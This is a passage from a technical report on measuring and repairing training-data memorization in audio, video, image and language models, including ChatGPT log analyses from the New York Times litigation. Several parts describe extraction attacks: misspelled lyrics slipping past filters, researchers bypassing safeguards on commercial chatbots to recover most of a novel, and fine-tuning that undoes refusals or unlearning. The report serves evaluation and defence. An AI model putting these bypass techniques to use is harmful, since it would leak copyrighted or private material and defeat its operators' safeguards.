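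In the remaining, clearer case, the model reproduced a training recording that the user had not supplied, and did so again in all eight repeats with the same inputs. When the researchers removed the accompanying music from the inputs, the model did not reproduce the recording in any of eight attempts, so a test with sparse prompts would have missed it. The audit did not cover vocals, bass or drums.

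These results cast doubt on earlier tests. Developers checked MusicLM and MusicGen for matching audio tokens, and tested two Stable Audio models with CLAP and by listening. If those detectors perform as badly on other models as they did on MixAudio, the tests could have missed most copied melodies. *YuE* (2025) used a detector of cover versions instead to test a song generator. The developers gave the model 30 seconds of each of 1,200 training songs and the original lyrics, then compared the outputs with the training songs. The highest similarities were well below those between known covers. But these were the top 1% of all pairs, or about 14,400 pairs, so a few copied songs would barely have changed the result.

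The similarity measure can also exaggerate the benefit of a mitigation. In *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Audio Open's outputs away from the nearest training clip, as measured by CLAP. Average CLAP similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.40, but similarity by another embedding model fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The score for how well outputs matched their prompts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.14. A developer should test a mitigation with a similarity measure that the mitigation doesn't use.

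To test for copied lyrics, a developer can transcribe the singing and apply the tests for text. *Leveraging Whisper Embeddings for Audio-based Lyrics Matching* (2025) matches lyrics from the audio without a transcript. The developer should also prompt the model with misspelled lyrics that sound like the originals. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes attacks in which such lyrics got past filters and led models to reproduce memorized songs, because the models had linked the sounds of the words to the music.

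To test whether a model leaks a person's voice, the tester compares the output with recordings of many speakers and checks how high the suspected speaker ranks. *Beyond Text* (2025) did this with 1,000 candidates, using different recordings from those the system had been given. The leak in that experiment came from audio the system had looked up, not from memorization. A high rank shows that the output resembles the person's voice, but doesn't show that it copies a particular recording.

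None of these tests has an accepted threshold for music. MusicGen's developers required 80% of the audio tokens to match, Stable Audio's chose a CLAP threshold by hand, and YuE's set none. Kim and colleagues flagged the 5% of outputs with the closest matches when the model worked from unseen music. This gives a consistent number of cases to listen to but doesn't define a copy. A Munich court did its own musicological analysis when it ruled in July 2026 that the music generator Suno had reproduced six existing songs from its training data, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

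### Video

A generated video can copy the content of a training frame, the motion in a training video, or both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested for each separately in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*. For content, they compared every generated frame with every training frame and took the highest SSCD similarity score, so one copied frame was enough to flag the video. For motion, they calculated the direction and speed at which each part of the picture moved, then looked for three consecutive steps that matched a training video. They ignored still scenes and simple camera pans. Without that filter, the motion test agreed much less with human judges (an AUC of 0.758 instead of 0.974).

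The researchers used the captions of the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video collection. They set the thresholds at 0.4 for content and 0.5 for motion:

| Model | Copied content | Copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |

These shares come from prompts chosen to trigger copying in models that are now old, and there is no rate for unseen videos to compare them with. The motion figures are less certain than the others. *VidLeaks* (2026) argues that matching motion pixel by pixel is unreliable because video models learn random textures of movement instead of exact paths. Its method generates several videos from one prompt and measures how consistently the scene develops. That can help show whether a video was in the training data, but not whether an output copies it.

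Video models can also reproduce still images from training data. Many start from an image generator, and ModelScope copied images from its generator's training data in 15.4% of outputs on prompts known to trigger copying. A developer should therefore search the image data as well as the video data.

Searching so much data for every output is slow, but a signal that is faster to compute can help choose which captions to test. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, and a memorized caption changes this prediction unusually strongly. Chen and colleagues detected copied content with an AUC of 0.892 after the first step, which took 0.7 seconds, and 0.978 after all 50 steps, which took 35 seconds. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how to set thresholds for such signals in image models so that the false-alarm rate over a whole generation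 stays below a chosen limit.

### Copies, characters and styles

A model can draw a recognizable person without copying any training image. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clear likeness that was far from every training image, so Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorized. They note that such an image could still harm someone's privacy.

Protected characters raise the same problem. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that a model trained only on pictures of a character standing can draw the character dancing, and that the new picture may still infringe copyright, though a copy detector could easily miss it. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) instead uses a vision model to check whether each output depicts a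 named character. Some of its prompts to the image generator describe the character without the name, such as "A famous mouse character from an old American animation".

In *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026) matched video frames against reference pictures of 50 characters. With a similarity threshold of 0.77, their detector flagged 138 of 139 videos of protected characters and none of 112 other videos. However, they had given the generator those same reference pictures to make the videos of protected characters, and they explicitly left memorization out of the study. A character that a model reproduces from its training data, perhaps in a new pose, would probably be harder to detect. The threshold suits their detector and dataset, so another developer would have to set a new one.

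Imitating a style is even further from copying a work. People do it by putting an artist's name in the prompt or by fine-tuning a model on as few as 20 of the artist's works (*StyleGuard*, 2025). The resulting pictures may not resemble any one work closely enough for SSCD to flag them, so a low copying rate doesn't show that a model can't imitate an artist. *CopyJudge* (2025) addresses pictures that fall between a copy and a shared style. It has several vision models debate whether two images are "substantially similar", the standard courts use, because a distance between images doesn't capture that standard. A developer can use these judgments to choose cases for a lawyer to review, but should report them separately from the rate of memorized copies.

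## How often do finished products repeat training text?

Most people use a model only through a product, whose instructions, sampling settings, refusals and filters affect what they see. A model can therefore have memorized a whole novel even if the chatbot built on it almost never repeats a sentence from it. Developers need to test the model and the product separately, because neither result predicts the other.

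### Why the two results can differ

If a user pastes in the opening of an article, a chat-trained model may return a summary or a refusal instead of the next paragraph. But Banaei and colleagues found that most of the effect of training on a document remains after chat training.

System instructions and sampling settings also affect whether a memorized passage appears, without changing the weights. A developer can change either after launch, so the results of a product test apply only to the instructions and settings tested.

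A developer may also offer the same model in several forms. OpenAI offers its models through the ChatGPT app, business accounts and an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to a model. API customers can write their own instructions and change some settings, so finding no repeated training text in the app is only weak evidence that the API won't produce any.

If the model test finds copying but the product test doesn't, the product depends on its refusals and filters to block the copied text. That text will come out if someone gets around them or if the developer later publishes the weights. If the product copies text that the model can't produce alone, the likely source is a web search or the user's own prompt.

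### Twenty million conversations

The best public figures on ordinary use come from the New York lawsuits that the *New York Times* and four other groups of news publishers brought against OpenAI. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about one copy per 830,000 conversations.

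The publishers' experts ran their own searches and, according to OpenAI's summary, found rates of 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. Each expert apparently searched only for their own clients' works, so a publisher with fewer articles would tend to have a lower rate even if the model had memorized its articles equally well.

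The experts can't all have used the same denominator either, because 0.000002% of 20 million conversations is less than half a conversation. A larger set of logs was available. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) mentions 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, a combined rate of 0.00006%. The 108 million appear to be the original 20 million and another 88 million that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026. Those 88 million date from before OpenAI installed a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The older logs didn't raise the combined rate, as they should have if the filter were the main reason for the low rate. This suggests that few users were asking for articles in the first place, though the comparison is shaky because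 it relies on different experts' counts.

All these rates are shares of every conversation, whatever its topic, so they combine how often people ask for something that could bring out an article with how often the product then copies it. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled conversations would contain relevant information. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, and 24 copies would be 2% to 12% of them. These percentages are rough, because the estimate came before anyone had searched the sample and "relevant" covers more than requests for articles. Even so, the choice of denominator can change the result greatly.

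Even at a rate as low as 24 in 20 million, a product with a billion conversations a week would produce about 1,200 copies of these publishers' works in that time. It would also copy text the search didn't look for, such as lyrics, code and other publishers' articles. In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI puts the rate for their books at no more than 0.00007% of logs, with copies typically a few dozen words long (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026)).

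The longest verbatim copies that OpenAI reports from the news publishers' works were 29 and 43 words long. The standard extraction test, which requires a match of about 37 words, would have missed the 29-word copy. A search for verbatim text also misses near copies, and the masking of personal details may have hidden some exact ones. News stories contain many names, and if the masking software replaces each name with a placeholder, one long copy becomes several short ones, and the search may miss all of them.

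### The dispute over the logs and the search tools

OpenAI takes these numbers as proof that copying is extremely rare and that people don't use ChatGPT to reproduce old news. The publishers reject the sample of 20 million conversations. In a motion of July 9, 2026, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

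The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of hiding tools it could have used to answer this question years earlier. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of ChatGPT outputs for specific content. The plaintiffs say an OpenAI witness contradicted both statements under oath in April 2026. They say OpenAI had run a program called Project Giraffe, which searched the training data for *Times* articles, sorted them by how likely a model was to reproduce them, and tested for copying. By June 2023 the program had also collected 78 million past conversations and removed the identifying details. Much of the testimony is redacted, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the tools did.

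OpenAI denies the accusation, which a spokesperson called "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal answer in August, OpenAI said that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that they were presenting routine practices in a large lawsuit as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier told the court that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a question that was closely related to the publishers' but different.

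Wang ruled on parts of this in March 2026, finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness for an earlier round of questioning, and that its lawyers' objections and the witness's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). She postponed a decision on penalties. The July motion was still pending in September, so the publishers held back their claims against OpenAI about ChatGPT's outputs and pressed them only against Microsoft, PPC Land reports. On November 2, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

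The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. The replacements alone probably changed the rate little. The intended sample would have contained ten times as many copies only if the missing tenth had contained them at more than 80 times the rate of the rest. The News Plaintiffs also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, but this affects the measurement of copying from web pages, not from memory.

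Deletions before the sampling are harder to dismiss. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer conversations, including ones that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI says such deletions respect users' choices. Whatever the court decides, people may delete some kinds of conversation more than others, and nobody can now check whether the missing conversations contained more copying.

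### Trying to force copies

Both sides also prompted the models themselves. The table shows what each test counted, as OpenAI describes it:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about 710 random works | Copies in more than 68,000 outputs | 0 |
| OpenAI's expert, more than 9,400 prompts meant to force copying of 19 random works | Average share of each work's text | 2.3% |
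| Publishers' experts, more than 250 million prompts | Share of works with any text reproduced | Under 2.6% |
| Same test, only the works with text reproduced | Average share of each work's text | Under 4.4% |

The first test's 68,000 outputs covered only 710 works. The hundred or so outputs on each article are far from independent, so the number of works is a better measure of the test's size. With no hits among 710 works, the 95% upper bound on the share of works repeated is about 0.4%. Some of the 710 were probably never in the training data. PPC Land reports that, by OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million claimed works there. If the same proportion holds for the sample, the test covered about 410 works that the models could have memorized, and the bound rises to about 0.7%.

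In the second test, the average of 2.3% across 19 articles could mean that the product repeated a sentence from every article, or that it repeated about 44% of one article (19 × 2.3%) and none of the others.

The publishers' experts used models that OpenAI had never released and settings available only through the API, so their results are closer to a test of the model than of ChatGPT as a product. The 2.6% is a share of the works claimed by the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, not of the 250 million prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a prompt succeeds. Some of the claimed works may never have been in the training data. If 58% of them were, which is the share for all the publishers together, the limit rises to about 4.5% of the works the models trained on.

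OpenAI emphasizes how little text came out after so much effort. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it calls the newspaper's original examples "forced regurgitation" and says they don't reflect how people use ChatGPT. That is a fair description of ordinary use. But the *Times* alone claims about six million works, so a share near the 2.6% limit would mean more than 150,000 works with some memorized text.

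The results of the two forced tests are also hard to reconcile. If 2.6% of works yield 4.4% of their text and the others yield nothing, the average over all works is about 0.1%, but OpenAI's expert got 2.3% from works chosen at random. That expert used about 500 prompts per work, while the publishers' experts could have averaged only a few dozen if they covered all their clients' works. This difference could explain part of the gap, as could different rules for what counted as a match. A developer who publishes such a figure should state the number of prompts per work and the shortest match that counts.

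### Whole books from four products

A user who wants a particular text may still be able to get it, despite the low rates in ChatGPT's logs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) reports experiments on four commercial systems from 2025. The researchers measured how much of a book each system reproduced, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages because a model could produce short matches by chance. Without bypassing any safeguards, they obtained 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They bypassed the safeguards on the other two systems and obtained 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

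These numbers are not a ranking of the four systems. Each comes from a single run, the settings differed between systems, and the researchers did not try to find the most that any system could produce. They present the results as specific to these experiments and make no claim about which system carries more risk overall. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects where it refused, and its weights may hold much more of the book.

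The book is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, yet most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months after the researchers notified the companies.

A product can thus copy news articles in about one conversation in a million and still reproduce most of a novel on request. The rate measured in logs depends heavily on what people ask. The success rate among users who want the text is often more useful to a developer, because their share of the traffic can change quickly if someone posts a prompt that works. Courts may weigh the two rates differently. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) for judging outputs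 under realistic conditions.

### Estimating ordinary use before launch

A product that nobody has used yet has no logs to search, so a developer has to estimate its ordinary-use rate from substitutes.

The test that takes the least effort uses a set of realistic prompts. Testers write the kinds of questions they expect users to ask, including requests for summaries, quotations, lyrics and help with homework about a named book, and run them through the complete product. OpenAI's test on 710 works was roughly like this. The test can show whether innocent questions produce copied text, but not how often this will happen, because nobody knows what share of future users will ask each question. It also misses questions the testers didn't think of.

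With users' consent, a developer can run their prompts from an earlier product through the new one and search the replies for training text. This tests the new product on real questions in their real proportions. At the rate in the ChatGPT logs, the developer would have to replay about 2.5 million randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one copy of the publishers' works.

Sampling risky requests separately takes far fewer conversations than sampling all requests at random. Suppose one past conversation in 10,000 asks for the text of a particular work, and the new product copies text in 1% of those. Replaying 10,000 of these conversations would produce about 100 copies, while replaying 10,000 random conversations would have a 99% chance of producing none. Multiplying 1% by one in 10,000 shows that this kind of request leads to copying in one in a million conversations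 overall.

Replaying recorded conversations through a new model also has limits. People who agree to share their conversations may ask different things from people who don't, and the recordings usually leave out deleted chats and business accounts. Users may also have stopped asking for things the old product refused. Long conversations are especially hard to replay because the later questions respond to what the old model wrote, and they no longer make sense if the new model answers differently at the start.

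Only a staged rollout measures real use of the new product. The developer releases it to a small share of users, searches their conversations for copied text, and expands access if the rate is acceptable. The search requires a tool that compares replies with the training data, and the developer should run it inside the company before software masks any names. Each record should also note whether the product searched the web, so that text copied from web pages isn't counted as memorized.

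A small rollout can miss rare copying. If 100,000 conversations contain no copies, the upper bound on the copying rate is still 0.003%, which is 25 times the rate in the ChatGPT logs. Early users may also be more technical than later ones, or more inclined to test the product's limits. Any copy the rollout finds has already reached a user, so a developer should not rely on this method for medical records or other material that can do serious harm if it leaks even once.

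## What can be done when a test fails?

A developer can repair a leaking model by changing its training data, its training objective, its trained weights or the output that users see. Changing the data or the objective requires a new training run, which is often practical for fine-tuning but seldom for large-scale pre-training.

### Removing repeated text

*FOLD* (2026) distinguishes exact deduplication, which removes identical documents or fragments, from fuzzy deduplication, which also removes near copies. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which models trained on deduplicated data generated a tenth as much memorized text as models trained on the original data.

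Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so developers usually find near copies with MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and estimates the similarity of two documents from short fingerprints of those runs. Similarity is the number of runs that occur in both documents, divided by the number that occur in either. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses runs of five tokens and treats two texts as near duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8.

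This rule misses copies with small, scattered changes. A 100-token passage contains 96 runs of five tokens. Changing every tenth token alters 46 of them, so the two versions share 50 of 142 distinct runs, a similarity of only 0.35. Deleting repeated stretches of 50 tokens, another common rule, would also miss the copy.

Models still learn from such copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token canaries along with altered copies and used membership inference to measure how much each altered copy added to memorization. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B, where 1 means that an altered copy counts as much as an exact one:

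| Change to the copy | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Shilov and colleagues then searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already halved the original data by removing near-identical documents, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each, because a passage can appear in many documents that are otherwise different. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had about 4,000 near copies within 14 edits. Deleting repeated 50-token stretches would still leave about 2,500 copies of each sequence within 20 edits.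 Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French towns that differ only in the name and a few facts. These sequences were chosen for their many copies, so the counts don't describe typical text.

A stricter rule, such as deleting repeated stretches of 20 tokens, would catch more near copies but also delete useful text and leave holes in documents. A developer could apply it only to sensitive sources, such as customer conversations. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with a different document about the same confidential project. No two prompts match, but a model trained on all of them could piece the details together.

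Removing memorized personal details may require searching the training data by name. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that a model had memorized even though the data had no exact duplicates of them. When the researchers removed text containing matching names from the latest batch of training data and repeated that stage of training, the model memorized only 10 of the addresses.

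After deduplicating and retraining, the developer should repeat the extraction test on the passages that failed and on others that still have many near copies in the training data. Choosing passages by their number of exact copies would make the test too easy to pass, because deduplication has removed those copies.

### Leaving tokens out of the training objective

In ordinary training, every token of a passage counts toward the loss, so the model learns to predict all of them. The Goldfish loss leaves some out:

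L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gₜ log Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Gₜ is 1 if token t counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each omitted token without that training, and a wrong prediction usually leads the rest of the output away from the original.

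The gaps must fall in the same places each time the passage occurs, or one copy will supply the tokens that another leaves out. Liu and colleagues exploited this to teach a model a whole social media post from altered copies, each missing different tokens. Developers therefore choose the gaps with a hash, a calculation on the preceding tokens that always gives the same answer for the same text.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Apertus*, training open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. They left out 2% of tokens. To measure recall, they inserted passages from old books on Project Gutenberg into the training data between 1 and 128 times, then gave the models prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and generated the next 500. They compared each output with the original using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest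 sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

Average scores stayed between 0.16 and 0.20 for both models at every number of repetitions and every prefix length, about the same as for passages the models had never seen. With greedy decoding, the models often got stuck in loops, which could have produced low scores even for memorized text. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random sampling. This removed most of the loops, but the scores stayed at the same level.

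Apertus has no counterpart trained with the ordinary loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared the ordinary loss with the Goldfish loss in smaller experiments. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages. The models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on other tasks.

Apertus did memorize some passages from famous works. Of 10,672 inserted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from famous works including the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. These texts also appear across the web with different line breaks and spacing. A single extra token changes the hash and therefore which tokens are hidden, so the web copies exposed tokens that were hidden in the Gutenberg copies. The 22 works are in the public domain, but the same could happen with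 a modern bestseller copied on many sites.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that the Goldfish loss, which the institute also used for Apertus 1.5, "disables" verbatim memorization of sequences longer than 50 tokens. That claim is too strong, even apart from the 22 failures. If each token has a 2% chance of being left out of the loss, the chance that none are left out is 36% (0.98⁵⁰) for a 50-token sequence and 13% for a 100-token sequence. A model can also correctly predict many of the tokens that are left out, such as "the".

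Short secrets get even less protection, since a ten-token phone number has an 82% chance of containing no gap. The Apertus team separately replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but didn't list phone numbers among the details it removed. Differential privacy gives a formal limit that covers such records, but it reduces the model's capability more.

Leaving out more tokens can also weaken the model. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) found that models trained with a third or a quarter of tokens left out memorized less but predicted ordinary text less well. The Goldfish loss also doesn't erase what a model has already learned. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it to train existing models further on Wikipedia, leaving out half the tokens. Exact copying fell to about the level of unseen text, but rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter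 model, probably because that model had learned the missing tokens in its original training.

A retest should include 50-token suffixes as well as long ones, since a short copied stretch barely changes a score averaged over 500 tokens. It should also include works that exist in several editions.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen material, called the forget set. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining without the forget set as the gold standard but too expensive for modern language models. The simplest substitute is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable. This can damage the model's other abilities, so developers often train on other data at the same time to preserve them.

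Methods that target specific memorized text still typically make a model less useful, according to *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026). The paper reports that memorization fell and capability improved when models were instead trained on text they had generated from an empty prompt. This method isn't given specific text to forget, so a developer can't count on it to remove a particular book.

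The main weakness of unlearning is that further training on harmless text can bring the material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage.

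Yoon and colleagues tested whether the subject of the new text or its form brought the forgotten material back. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. One contained questions about the same ten authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded like the questions about the forgotten names. When the model had been made to unlearn with 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same authors recovered none of the forgotten names, while fine-tuning on the other authors' names recovered forgotten names within a few steps.

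*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, concluded that relearning works better when the new data overlaps more with the forgotten data. Yoon and colleagues object that *BLUR*'s more relevant datasets were also larger, so training on them ran longer. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and compared the highest scores reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about wizards. A developer therefore can't protect an unlearned model by telling customers to avoid certain subjects.

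The procedure used by Yoon and colleagues also works well as a retest. The developer fine-tunes the repaired model on several harmless datasets, including one that copies the format of the forget set, for the same number of steps on each. Recovery of the forgotten text can peak early and then fall, so the developer tests for it after each step and reports the worst result. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning made recovery much harder and did less damage to the model.

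The effects of newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) fine-tuned a model on two of the five topics it had unlearned, then asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 9 after 1,000. In a similar test, a model trained with an older method designed to resist relearning rose to 58% on the paper's measure. The questions tested factual knowledge, however, and a model that can't answer them might still recite a passage from its training data.

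Chat training gives even less assurance, since its purpose isn't to remove anything. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced a lot of text from the books tested and the chat version reproduced very little, but fine-tuning the chat version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought most of it back, including text by other authors. The objections to the study's five-word measure matter less here, because the study used the same measure for every version.

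### Text that only seems forgotten

A model can also become able to reproduce a passage again without anyone trying to recover it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked passages that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had apparently trained on only once. They prompted each checkpoint with the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the original text. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at one checkpoint and fewer than 10 at a later one, though the model had not trained on them again.

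The researchers suspected that the passages had been in the weights all along. They added a small amount of random noise to every weight in the earlier checkpoint and generated the continuation again, repeating this 200 times for each passage and keeping the closest match. This recovered many of the passages that would later reappear, but not passages the model had never seen or had seen without memorizing. Taking 200 samples from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures didn't recover the reappearing passages, so an ordinary extraction test would have missed them.

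The passages described as appearing only once in the training data may have had near copies there, because the researchers excluded only passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text. Two of their printed examples are an automatic message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, both of which probably occur in many slightly different versions. This weakens the claim about rare text, but the model had still stored passages that the usual test didn't find.

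Duan and colleagues propose treating an unusually low loss on a passage as a sign of memorization, even if the model doesn't reproduce the passage, because the hidden passages had a much lower loss than unseen text. They don't set a threshold, but the developer can use matched controls to set one.

A normal loss after unlearning is weaker evidence of forgetting, because gradient ascent raises the loss directly and may leave other traces of the data. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) note in *Forget What Comes Next* that some training examples remain statistically detectable after unlearning. Their method tries to remove the link between the forgotten tokens and the internal signals the model uses to predict them. Until such methods have a longer track record, a developer should run both the loss check and the relearning test.

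### Filtering the output

A hosted product can also block memorized text with a filter, which usually works like a search index:

1. Convert the protected texts to lower case and remove punctuation and extra spaces.
2. Split them into overlapping runs of, say, ten words, and store a hash of each run.
3. Process the model's output in the same way as it appears, and look up each run.
4. If enough consecutive runs match the same work, stop the output or generate a different answer.

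Looking up a hash takes almost no time, even in a very large index. The product has to hold back the model's latest few words until the filter has checked them, or the user will see the start of the passage before the filter blocks it.

The length of the run determines which copies the filter misses. With ten-word runs, an output that changes every tenth word never matches, though a reader would recognize the text. Five-word runs would catch it but would also match common phrases, so the filter has to require many matches close together. This catches more near copies but also blocks more legitimate quotations. A translation shares almost no runs with the original. To catch one, the developer could also index translations, or compare meanings with an embedding model, though that comparison may also flag summaries and other books on the same subject.

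A filter can only block what is in its index, so phone numbers and other short details need separate lists. The developer also needs to apply the filter to versions of the model that customers fine-tune. Liu and colleagues attribute some of their lower scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Google's output filters, but the versions they fine-tuned still produced long copied passages.

Another approach changes how the product picks words, without retraining the model. TokenSwap, the method in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM*, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from a much smaller model that has memorized less. On Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times in training, it reduced copying about as much as the Goldfish loss did.

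None of this protects an open-weight model, because users can run the weights without the filter or TokenSwap. Refusals trained into the weights are little better, since users can reverse them with further training, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out. A model whose weights will be published therefore has to pass the test with every filter turned off.

To retest a filter, the developer runs the complete product on exact copies, lightly edited copies and translations of the indexed works, and counts how many get through. The same test should include ordinary requests for short quotations, standard contracts and open-source licenses, to measure how often the filter blocks something it shouldn't.

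### Verifying the repair

Before starting a repair, the developer should divide the passages that failed, and others like them, into two groups, one to guide the repair and one to use only in the final test. Otherwise the repair may only suppress the passages that guided it. Near copies should stay in the same group, because a passage isn't really held out if a slightly different version of it guided the repair. If the final test fails and the developer adjusts the repair, they need new passages for the next test.

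Suppose the original model reproduces 40 of 2,000 held-out passages, each from a different document, and the repaired model reproduces none. The measured rate has fallen from 2% to zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.15%. If the repaired model reproduces 12 of the 40 passages again after fine-tuning on harmless data, the repair has hidden some of the text instead of removing it. That might be acceptable for a hosted product that nobody can fine-tune, but not for downloadable weights.

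The developer also has to score the matched controls again with the repaired model. If unlearning makes all text 1,000 times less probable, fewer training passages will pass the old threshold, even though the gap between them and the controls hasn't changed. Image researchers generated new controls for each mitigation for the same reason. The test should also cover records outside the forget set, because *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports that removing some people's details can lead a model to memorize other people's.

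Finally, the developer should compare the two models' scores on each test, because a small drop in the average can hide a large drop on a task that a customer needs. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed fine-tuning data with restrictive licenses, the average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Nearly all of the loss came from two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score on one of them fell from 0.513 to 0.253, while several scores on other benchmarks rose.

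## What do courts and regulators require developers to show?

Test results can help courts and regulators decide whether data protection law applies to a model, whether its weights are an unlawful copy of someone's work, and whether the developer has done enough to prevent copied outputs. Most of their answers to these questions are recent, and several are under appeal or not binding.

### When is a model anonymous?

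The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. A company that runs an anonymous model therefore needs no legal basis under the GDPR for the personal data the model was trained on. The main official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR.

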